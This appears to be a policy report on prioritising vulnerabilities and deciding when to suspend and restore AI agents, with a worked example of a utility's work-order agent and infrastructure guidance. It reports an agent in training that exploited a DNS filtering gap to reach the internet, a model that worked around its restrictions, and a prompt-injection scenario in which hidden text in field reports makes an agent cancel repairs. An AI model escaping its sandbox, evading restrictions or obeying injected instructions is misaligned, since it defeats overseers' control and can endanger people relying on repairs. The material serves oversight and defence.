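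Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these vulnerabilities, and that share has stayed roughly stable. The number of exploited vulnerabilities is still growing, though more slowly than the total. Cisco's security researchers found that published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US list of exploited ones rose by 37% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release had 1,415 security advisories, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

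An operator that tried to fix every flaw in order of discovery would therefore spend nearly all its time on flaws nobody is exploiting. Ranking them by technical severity is not enough either. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider evidence of exploitation, the system's exposure, and the effect its failure would have on the business.

Waiting to install a patch has become riskier, however, because the patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch and work out how to attack anyone who has not installed it.

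Finding flaws has also outpaced fixing them. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use a Claude model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, covered a critical analysis by VulnCheck. The figures behind it come from Anthropic's public records of 2 November:

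| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Findings they confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Findings marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Findings marked as fixed | 217 |

The largest number counts vulnerability candidates, only about a sixth of which reviewers had checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The count of fixes is also incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair flaws in their own products without the repairs appearing in Anthropic's records. Later in November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure of 629 confirmed patches for the 5,087 flaws, which were spread over 680 open-source projects.

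Even by the higher figure, only about one in eight had a confirmed patch. The work of checking reports may be part of the reason. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the volunteers and staff who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge rival sources, but the gap between reports and fixes is also large in Anthropic's own figures.

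Maintainers will soon have less time to fix a flaw before its details are published. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for others. Details of a flaw may therefore become public before a patch exists, so an operator should have a compensating control ready, such as a way to disconnect the affected component from the agent.

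### How US agencies decide what to fix first

The main US rule on this in late 2026 is CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive of 10 June for federal civilian agencies. It builds on two earlier directives, including BOD 22-01, which created CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2021. Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must follow the new deadlines from 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use. Other organisations may choose to follow the directive.

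To set a deadline, an agency answers four yes-or-no questions. They form a decision tree based on SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method for ranking vulnerabilities by the response they need. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the inputs:

- Known exploitation: is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue?
- Exposure: can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
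- Automation: can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain total control of the software or all the information on the system, or only part?

CISA publishes the answers to three of these questions for every CVE ID. The agency has to determine exposure itself, because that depends on where it has installed the software. The answers lead to these deadlines:

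| Exposure and automation | Not in catalogue, partial impact | Not in catalogue, total impact | In catalogue, partial impact | In catalogue, total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
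| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

The investigation is a check for signs that an attacker has already compromised the system. Once a flaw is in the catalogue, the agency has at most 14 days to fix it. Even a flaw that would give an attacker total control can wait until the next major upgrade if nobody has exploited it, outsiders cannot reach it and the attack is hard to automate.

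If an agency takes a system off the internet, the deadline for fixing an automatable flaw with total impact rises from 3 days to 60, unless the flaw is in the catalogue, in which case it stays at 3. This exception seems sensible, since an attacker already in the network could reach the system from inside. FedRAMP similarly lets cloud providers leave a flaw partly fixed if they have weakened it enough that attackers can no longer automate its exploitation or reach it over the internet.

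Repair deadlines can be urgent. On Tuesday, 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use.

The catalogue also includes a rule for products that nobody can repair. Under the earlier directive, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* told agencies to remove a product from their networks if its vendor no longer supported it or they could not update it for another reason. A current entry in WatchStack's *CISA KEV Catalog*, a copy of the list, tells agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, and to stop using the product if none are available. The newer wording matters for AI because a language model that nobody can fully protect from prompt injection would fail a strict demand for a complete fix, but an operator can almost always find some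 mitigation.

### Flaws in learned behaviour

These tools work for bugs in the software around a model but are poorly suited to weaknesses the model has learned. CISA confirmed in July 2026 that a catalogue entry needs a CVE ID, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on mitigation. A general tendency to follow hidden instructions may have no CVE ID, because it belongs to a kind of model rather than to one product. A vendor could still register a specific flaw, such as a missing permission check that lets a prompt injection reach private files. That flaw could go into the catalogue and the vendor could patch it, but the model would still be as likely to follow hidden instructions as before.

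The evidence requirement is another obstacle. CISA's explanation of its criteria, written under the earlier directive, defines active exploitation as running malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. An attacker can get the agent to cancel the repair by hiding an ordinary English sentence in a field report. The agent uses its own tools and permissions, and the attacker may never run any code, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude the attack.

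The exposure question can also mislead. The distributor might answer that outsiders cannot reach its agent because it runs on an internal network, even though any contractor can send it a report. For a language model, a better question is who can add text to its input.

The decision tree also deals poorly with attacks that succeed only some of the time. CERT/CC classes an exploit as having partial impact if it gives the attacker only an "importantly low" chance of total control. An attack on a model that works once in 200 attempts might qualify, even though an attacker who can automate the attempts can repeat them until one works. Treating the impact as partial could extend the deadline for an exposed system from 3 days to 14, giving attackers more time to keep trying.

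A reviewer can still adapt the four questions by asking whether anyone has used the attack on a similar system, who can supply the agent's inputs, whether software can repeat the attempts, and what the agent's privileges would let an attacker do. The deadline should then apply to a compensating control, since a patch may never arrive. If outsiders are already using hidden instructions to cancel repairs, the distributor could, within three days, remove the agent's power to cancel orders and check its past cancellations against the crews' own records. Retraining the model could come later.

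## Suspension: when to take a system offline and when to bring it back

Suspension means taking a system out of service temporarily, with conditions for its return. An operator can suspend one function or the whole system. For example, the distributor switches off part of its system when it removes the agent's power to cancel orders. Comiter's clause mentions only taking a system offline, but there are several steps between full operation and shutdown.

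| Measure | What the distributor would do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one feature | Stop the agent from opening attachments | Details that crews send in forms and photographs |
| Cut tool access | Remove the agent's power to cancel orders | Planners' time, since they must cancel unneeded repairs |
| Limit users | Accept reports only from its own crews | Contractors' reports, which now come by phone |
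| Switch to the fallback | Have planners write every order and ignore the agent's output | Nearly all of the agent's value |
| Full suspension | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials | Also the chance to watch it handle live reports |
| Withdrawal | Remove the agent permanently | The option of bringing it back |

If the agent keeps running after the switch to the fallback, it can still read a malicious report and act on it as long as its credentials work, even if nobody uses its output. A distributor that goes back to manual planning but leaves the agent connected therefore gets little of the protection of a suspension, despite most of the disruption.

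The smallest measure that blocks the attack is usually best if the operator knows how the attack works. If repairs are disappearing from the queue and nobody knows why, disabling attachments would only be a guess. It would be safer to stop the agent completely, find the cause, and then restore whatever the attacker could not have used.

### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a wider range of measures. They wrote for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, who host the model themselves and so control access to it. Their measures fall into five groups:

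- restrictions on users, such as blocking some customers or serving only an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or stopping a model from setting itself new sub-goals
- restrictions on use, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting off other software tools
- shutdown, from removing a model from the market to destroying it

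Operators can use most of these too. For example, if separate software lets the distributor's agent cancel at most two orders a day, an attacker who controls the agent can't cancel fifty repairs in one night.

Partial measures can also fail. In one of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to develop prompt injections faster than a company can block them. The company considers serving only approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes access for everyone.

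O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, decides who may act on them, and agrees fallbacks with customers. In the second stage, it monitors the model and investigates alerts. In the execution stage, it contains the incident, starts to remove the cause, and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. In the recovery stage, it tests the repaired model, restores service, and reviews what went wrong.

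Some suspension triggers have to be automatic because a system can do serious damage before people have time to confer. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But automatic triggers only cover problems somebody foresaw, so people also need the power to suspend a system themselves. One model is the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker could pull to pause production.

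This framework also affects operators because a vendor that follows it may suspend the model they depend on. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to allow such suspensions and to require fallbacks in critical infrastructure. The distributor could therefore lose its agent suddenly, even after judging it safe. The framework does not cover models that operators have downloaded.

Some of these ideas have since become more common. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies on whether they had tested their ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, or to restrict features such as web browsing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, including reporting them to outside bodies. However, a written procedure is weak evidence that a company would use it when doing so was expensive.

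### Why companies hesitate

A developer that suspends a model loses revenue during the outage, and some customers may never return. Suspension may also break customers' products, damage the developer's reputation, and breach contracts that promise a minimum uptime. Meanwhile, a less cautious competitor can keep selling a model with the same flaw.

O'Brien and colleagues worry that these pressures will grow as more people depend on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Both were so new that few customers had built anything on them. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of other businesses use in their products.

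Some remedies are fairly simple. The developer can write an exception for security suspensions into its contracts and decide on refunds in advance. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies share the losses through a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do. Competition is harder to deal with, because a company can't make its rivals stop too.

An operator faces similar pressures on a smaller scale. The manager who bought the agent may have to admit that the purchase was a mistake, and the losses from switching it off are immediate and certain, while the attack may never happen. Operators therefore have good reason to set the criteria for suspension in advance.

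### Criteria for suspension

Five considerations seem most relevant: whether attackers are already exploiting the weakness, whether a patch will arrive in time, how severe or irreversible the damage could be, whether a compensating control works, and whether a working fallback exists.

Exploitation is usually the most urgent of these, because the operator no longer has to guess whether anyone will attack. Exploitation alone doesn't always justify suspension, since an attack might only make a chatbot recite harmless poems. Suspension also shouldn't require evidence of exploitation, because a hidden instruction may leave no crash or suspicious file, and the operator could learn of the attack weeks late.

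The lack of a patch is a poor criterion on its own for suspending an AI system. Nobody can patch prompt injection out of a language model, so a rule requiring suspension until a patch arrives would permanently take offline every agent that reads outside text. A better criterion is whether any repair or control will reduce the risk enough before an attack is likely.

The case for suspension is stronger when the damage could be severe, especially if nobody can undo it. The distributor can restart an agent it suspended needlessly, but it can't undo an injury caused by a missed repair. This reasoning holds only if the suspension itself does no irreversible harm. If planners working by hand would miss more urgent repairs than the attacker would cancel, the same reasoning supports keeping the agent on.

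A compensating control can make suspension unnecessary, but only if the operator has tested it against the attack in question. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands at an approval step, and a control that weak would hardly be enough. Controls can also stop working once attackers learn about them, so the operator needs to repeatedly test any control that justifies keeping a system on.

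A working fallback makes suspension less disruptive, but it doesn't change how dangerous the system is. An operator without one should reduce the agent's autonomy as far as possible and rebuild the fallback by a fixed date.

The fallback should also be independent of the suspended system. An earlier version of the same model may be vulnerable to the same attack, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

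These criteria lead to the following rules:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| A tested control blocks the attack | Keep running with the control, and repair by the normal deadline |
| No control works, but the damage is small and reversible | Keep running, watch for attacks, and disable the affected feature if they occur |
| No control works, the damage is severe, and nobody seems to be exploiting the flaw | Reduce autonomy now, and suspend if the repair will take too long |
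| No control works, the damage is severe, attacks are under way or likely, and the fallback works | Suspend immediately |
| The same, but there is no working fallback | Cut the system to its safest useful function and start rebuilding the fallback |

"Too long" and "likely" still need numbers.

### The distributor's weekly break-even

Suppose the distributor's agent acts alone and the manual fallback is gone. Switching the agent off would lose the 4.0m a year it produces and add 3.0m in costs from the missing fallback. That makes 7.0m a year, or about 135,000 a week. A successful attack would cost 50m, so suspension is worthwhile when:

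weekly attack probability × 50m > 135,000

The break-even probability is about 0.27% a week.

A 10% yearly chance of a successful attack is about 0.2% a week, which is below the break-even point. The agent may therefore run until the distributor repairs it, although requiring approval would be better. If somebody publishes a hidden instruction that works on this product and the probability rises to 5% a week, the expected loss becomes 2.5m a week, nearly nineteen times the cost of keeping the agent off. In that case, the agent should stop acting without approval.

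It does not follow that the distributor should switch it off completely. In the earlier example, good supervision reduced the attack probability to a fifth, and limiting the agent to advice reduced it to a tenth and the damage to 5m. If those proportions still hold, the weekly figures are:

| Level | Benefit over being off | Attack probability | Expected loss | Net advantage over being off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
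| Acting alone | 135,000 | 5% | 2,500,000 | −2,365,000 |
| With human approval | 106,000 | 1% | 500,000 | −394,000 |
| Advice only | 77,000 | 0.5% | 25,000 | 52,000 |

Approval was the best choice in normal times but is now much worse than turning the system off. Advice only is still worthwhile because the planners have no other way to do the job. If the manual procedure worked, the agent's advice would be worth only about 19,000 a week, less than the expected loss of 25,000, and full suspension would be slightly better. This is why the last two rows of the decision table differ.

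The distributor often won't know whether an attack is under way. Suppose it hears a rumour of one, and the weekly risk is 5% if the rumour is true and 0.2% if it is false. With no fallback, stopping an agent that acts alone is worthwhile if the rumour has more than about a 1.4% chance of being true. A very weak suspicion is therefore enough to justify a short stop, because a week offline does far less harm than a successful attack.

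An attacker could abuse such a low threshold by starting rumours. To limit the cost, the distributor can restrict the agent to advice instead of stopping it, and give itself two days to compare recent cancellations with the crews' records. Restricting the agent to advice costs about 58,000 a week more than letting it act alone. If the distributor finds nothing, it returns the agent to its previous level.

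The calculation also assumes that every week offline costs the same. The first day may cost almost nothing because most orders can wait, while the third week may be expensive because the backlog is delaying urgent work. An operator should separately estimate the cost of a day, a week and a month offline.

### The PHP shutdowns of October 2026

Many governments had to make this kind of decision within a day when researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites whose programming language is known. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. PHP's developers announced the flaws on Tuesday, 20 October 2026, said they were preparing a fix, and released it at about 13:45 GMT the next day. CNBC's *Government websites in Europe and elsewhere go dark* (2026) reports that agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took sites offline before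 the fix was ready.

According to Ortutay's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (2026), the FBI advised operators to take websites offline if they couldn't update them immediately. The French and Danish governments were among those that took sites down (Reuters, *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble*, 2026). The Dutch cyber-security agency shut its own website, and Oxford City Council in Britain did the same as a precaution (Xinhua, *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe*, 2026).

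The case for suspension was strong by most of the five criteria. An attacker could take over the server, and the security company Cloudflare was already seeing early attacks. Cloudflare had added firewall rules to block them, but its chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, described these as only a stopgap. No patch was available for several hours. Being offline also caused little disruption for many sites, since people can usually wait a day to read a council's website. Britain's government said no large critical public services were affected.

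Announcing the PHP flaws probably increased the danger. OpenAI, which helped coordinate the repair, said AI seemed to have found them before any attacker did, yet attacks appeared within about a day of the announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, quotes a researcher who warned that with AI "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". If so, operators have less time to decide what to do after an announcement than they had a few years ago.

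A patch did not end every outage immediately. AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) quotes James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, as saying that some organisations were still waiting for the right patch and that patches need testing. Finland's government said on Thursday that it had resolved the disruption but was still restoring some missing content.

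It is hard to tell how much harm the shutdowns prevented. Japan's government took parts of some sites offline and had received no reports of damage from attacks, but the same would be true if nobody had tried to attack the sites. The decision still seems reasonable given what people knew at the time and how little disruption a short outage causes.

An operator of an AI system could follow the FBI's rule for bugs in the software around the model. The rule works less well for weaknesses the model has learned, because the PHP sites were waiting for a specific patch that the developers expected to release within a day or so. An operator that suspends an agent over prompt injection has no such patch to wait for, so it has to choose its own condition for ending the suspension.

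### Orders to disconnect

CISA has sometimes ordered US federal agencies to disconnect products when it no longer trusted the available defences. In December 2020 it told them to disconnect or power down affected versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, after attackers hid malicious code in its official updates.

The order on Ivanti's remote-access products shows how a decision can change when a control fails. In January 2024, CISA told agencies in Emergency Directive 24-01 to apply the vendor's temporary mitigation, because attackers were exploiting two flaws and there was no patch. Attackers then found ways around the mitigation, and on 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the products by the end of 2 February.

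Before reconnecting a device, an agency had to reset it to its factory state, rebuild it with corrected software, and replace any certificates, keys and passwords the attackers might have obtained. The agency also had to keep looking for intruders on connected systems.

This order is a useful precedent for AI agents because they hold credentials too. If an attacker controlled the distributor's agent for a week and copied its passwords, switching to a better model won't help. The operator should also check the agent's saved memory and any instructions it has passed to other agents. Factory resets work less well for agents, because a reset restores the original model together with whatever it has learned to obey.

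### Aviation's limits on flying with a known defect

Aviation authorities have gone further than most regulators in putting numbers on how long a machine may operate with a known defect. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes guidance on corrective action that includes these suggested limits:

| Estimated chance of a catastrophe per flying hour | Average time to correct the defect |
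|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 flying hours (about six months) |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 flying hours (about three weeks) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 flying hours (return to base) |

In every row, the probability multiplied by the time is 0.00015. Each aircraft is therefore allowed the same additional risk from a defect, and it reaches that limit sooner when the defect is more dangerous.

The distributor could set a similar allowance, such as at most a 1% chance that attackers will exploit any one known weakness before it is repaired. If the risk of exploitation is 0.2% a week, the distributor has five weeks to act. At 5% a week, it has about 34 hours. The break-even calculation alone would let an agent with a 0.2% weekly risk run indefinitely while everyone waits for a patch. With an allowance, the delay eventually becomes a reason to reduce the agent's autonomy or suspend it.

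The American regulator, the FAA, also estimates the risk to a whole fleet. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

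A fleet estimate is useful for AI because it includes risks that a review of one operator misses, such as a hidden instruction that works on all ten distributors at once. However, an estimate doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In the MAX case, the FAA's estimate was alarming, but the agency relied on the pilots as a compensating control until the software was ready, and the second accident came within three months.

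EASA's numbers don't transfer to AI. Aviation engineers can use tests and data from millions of flights to estimate how often a part fails. AI systems face attackers who look for the weakest targets and share methods that work, so the probability of a successful attack can rise from negligible to high in a day. An AI operator that used limits like EASA's would have to recalculate its deadline whenever somebody published a new attack.

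### AI services that went offline

There are few well-documented cases of companies suspending AI services over security, and they have different causes:

| Service | Time out of service | Trigger | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot | From March 2016, about 16 hours after launch; it never properly returned | Users manipulated it into posting abuse | Microsoft had to be able to anticipate malicious users better |
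| ChatGPT | Several hours on 20 March 2023 | A bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats | OpenAI had to patch the bug |
| Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot | From 5 September 2025, with no return date announced at the time | Attackers stole tokens that gave access to customers' data | Salesloft had to review and strengthen its security |
| An OpenAI model for long tasks, in internal use | An unspecified period before July 2026 | The model worked around its restrictions | OpenAI had to build and test new safeguards |

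Only Tay clearly involved an attack on what a model had learned or would say. ChatGPT had an ordinary software bug, so OpenAI could restore the service the same day. This small sample fits the general pattern that software bugs take less time to fix than weaknesses a model has learned.

Drift went through several degrees of suspension. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts with Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to those accounts. Google's researchers later found that the theft also affected other connections and advised customers to treat every token linked to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took the whole product offline on 5 September to review it.

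The attackers did not need to deceive the chatbot because the tokens gave them direct access to the data. The attack may have affected more than 700 organisations. A reviewer who tested only how Drift answered malicious messages would have missed the main danger, which was the number of other systems it could reach.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model that had misbehaved, though it was not under attack. OpenAI turned the incidents it had observed into new tests and improved both the model and its monitoring. It then replayed a small set of past tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored access only after these steps, and only to a limited group.

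Replaying real incidents is a good test because nobody has to guess what an attack might look like. But as OpenAI acknowledges, the model may not behave the same way twice, so one clean replay is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in work on its most capable models and published conditions for restarting. The pause covered training, evaluation and the use of these models with tools inside the company. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The pause is a weaker precedent for operators because OpenAI didn't have to cut off its customers.

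An incident on 20 September triggered the pause. An agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that converts website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI initially stopped only that training run and later decided on the wider pause.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before the first stop. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. An operator should therefore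 test its off switch on the running system and measure how long it takes to work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause, which are quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). It also decided to begin a new run, with more training against such behaviour, rather than restart the affected one.

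Closing the gap is a good condition because somebody can check whether it has been met. The condition on red-teaming is weaker, since a company can complete more tests whatever the results. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a third condition, that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. Confidence is even harder for an outsider to check, and OpenAI was judging its own work.

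The tests seem to have been worthwhile. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that its red-teaming agents had found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, which are sealed simulated computers. Closing only the DNS gap would have left these open. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A similar document would help an operator decide whether a suspended agent is ready to return, particularly if someone outside the project reviewed it.

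### Bringing a system back

O'Brien and colleagues did not specify what a developer should have to show before redeploying a model, although they wanted an extremely high bar for models that could cause a catastrophe. The cases above suggest some requirements for an operator.

The operator should first establish how the attack worked, or at least which parts of the system the attacker could reach. It should then test a copy of the repaired system with the same attacks it uses after any update. If the attacker may have obtained credentials, the operator needs to replace them before reconnecting anything, as the agencies with Ivanti devices had to. The operator should also test that the off switch works.

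The distributor can use its break-even calculation again to set the highest attack success rate it can accept. Suppose it rebuilt its manual procedure during the suspension, so it now loses only the agent's value by keeping the agent off, and it expects one serious attack attempt a week. An agent acting alone is then better than no agent only if each attempt has less than about a 0.15% chance of success. By the rule of thumb for tests with no successes, testers would need to see about 1,950 attempts fail in a row to show this.

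If supervisors must approve the agent's orders and catch 80% of the false ones, the agent can return after about 620 failed attempts. If they catch only 13.6%, the agent needs about 2,700, more than it would if it acted alone, because the approvals reduce its value without stopping many attacks. These figures again assume that the attempts are independent. Returning the agent with well-tested supervision is therefore easier to justify than returning it with full autonomy, and the distributor can decide about more autonomy later.

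A gradual return also limits the damage if the tests missed something. After its incident in July 2026, OpenAI checked research workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and in mid-August many were still on hold. The distributor could start by having the agent give advice for one region, then let it write routine orders with approval, and restore its power to cancel repairs last. Before each stage, the distributor should decide what would send the agent back.

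The people who depend on the system may need preparation too. When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, it required new software, wiring changes and a test flight for each aircraft, as well as new training for pilots. The distributor's supervisors may need practice catching the kind of false order they missed last time.

The backlog of field reports that arrived during the suspension may contain the attacker's instructions, and the agent could read hundreds of these reports within minutes of being switched on. Planners should process the backlog by hand, or the operator should let the agent read it only while the agent has no power to act.

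Someone other than the manager who wants the agent back should make the final decision. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this worked in COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill and the company or an independent safety board was concerned, the trial stopped. The board investigated and recommended restarting, restarting slowly with more tests, or staying stopped, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. A small distributor can't assemble a board for every incident, but it could ask an outside tester to confirm that the agent meets the conditions the distributor set before the repair began.

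The distributor should also set a deadline for the agent to meet these conditions. If the agent misses it, the distributor should withdraw the agent, delete its accounts and plan for permanent manual work or a different product. Without a deadline, the planners will keep treating their manual procedure as temporary, and nobody will hire the staff to run it properly.

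## Critical infrastructure: when switching off is also dangerous

When the electricity distributor suspends its work-order agent, planners have more work to do. If a water company switches off the software that runs its pumps and nothing takes over, the pressure in the pipes falls. Dirty groundwater can then seep in through cracks, and fire hydrants may stop working. The operator of such a system has to compare the risk of an attack with the physical harm that a shutdown could cause. That harm depends largely on how directly the AI controls the equipment.

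### The layers of an industrial network

Operational technology includes the controls of power stations and railways, and more ordinary systems such as a hospital's ventilation and fire alarms. Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model to show where AI appears. The last column here adds the likely effect of switching the AI off.

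| Level | What it contains | What AI may do there | If the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Little, but the sensors supply data for models elsewhere | No direct effect |
| 1 | Controllers for a single machine or process | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Equipment may lose control within seconds unless ordinary software takes over |
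| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models look for early signs of faults and alert staff | Staff have to watch the readings themselves |
| 3 | Systems for a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators | Slower decisions and more routine inspections |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents help with office work, and other AI looks for intruders | Delays, and weaker detection of attacks |

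Language models mostly run on the business networks, so prompt injection is mainly a problem there. The lower levels mostly use models that make predictions from sensor data, and an attacker there is more likely to falsify sensor readings or corrupt the training data.

But a system can sometimes send commands to levels below the one it runs on. The distributor's agent runs on the business network, but if it had credentials for the power switches, it could send commands to the bottom level. A reviewer should classify a system by the lowest level it can command.

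### What utilities use AI for

Some of the best public information comes from New York, where regulators began an audit of AI in electricity, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. According to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026), they must report twice a year and state whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning.

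Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists several AI systems already in use. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation. National Grid uses the GridCARE system to help free up capacity to connect very large customers.

None of these systems seems to send commands to equipment. If the Power Authority switched off its drone analysis, people would have to examine more of the data themselves, but the power would stay on. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the US advocacy group ARI, gives a similar example from transport, where the US transport department uses machine learning to predict flight delays.

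Utility Dive also lists uses closer to grid control, including demand response, in which customers change how much electricity they use to help balance the grid, and the coordination of many small power sources. A wrong signal in either system could affect thousands of homes at once. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though this funding does not show that control rooms use the tools.

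For most of these documented uses, then, the operator's role in critical infrastructure is a poor reason to keep a vulnerable system on. The hard cases are systems that control equipment, and an operator may not know which of its systems do. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's opinion, and the New York inventories should provide better evidence.

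### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners accept that AI has a place in operational technology, but want to keep it away from decisions that people's physical safety depends on. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer even when nobody is attacking it. The possibility of prompt injection strengthens the case against using models for these decisions.

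Read strictly, this only stops the model from making the decision itself. A model's advice to ignore a pressure alarm could do just as much harm if a control-room operator believes it. The agencies recognise that false information could lead people to run equipment unsafely. They suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear. It would also be sensible to bar anyone from dismissing a safety alarm on a model's advice alone.

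The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. This is hard to apply literally, since nobody can approve a change in pump speed every few seconds. The guidance offers a more practical arrangement for AI that updates control logic, in which the AI works within safety thresholds and a person steps in when a reading crosses one, another sensor gives a conflicting reading, or the equipment changes state. The thresholds should also limit how quickly settings can change. Otherwise an attacker could keep every reading within its permitted range and still wear out a pump by repeatedly starting and stopping it.

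Following several recommendations would make it easier to suspend an AI system later. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. They should also make sure that every process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual control. Their safety and incident plans should cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass it. Where possible, the industrial network should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent inbound access. If an AI system only receives copies of data, an operator can switch it off without touching the equipment.

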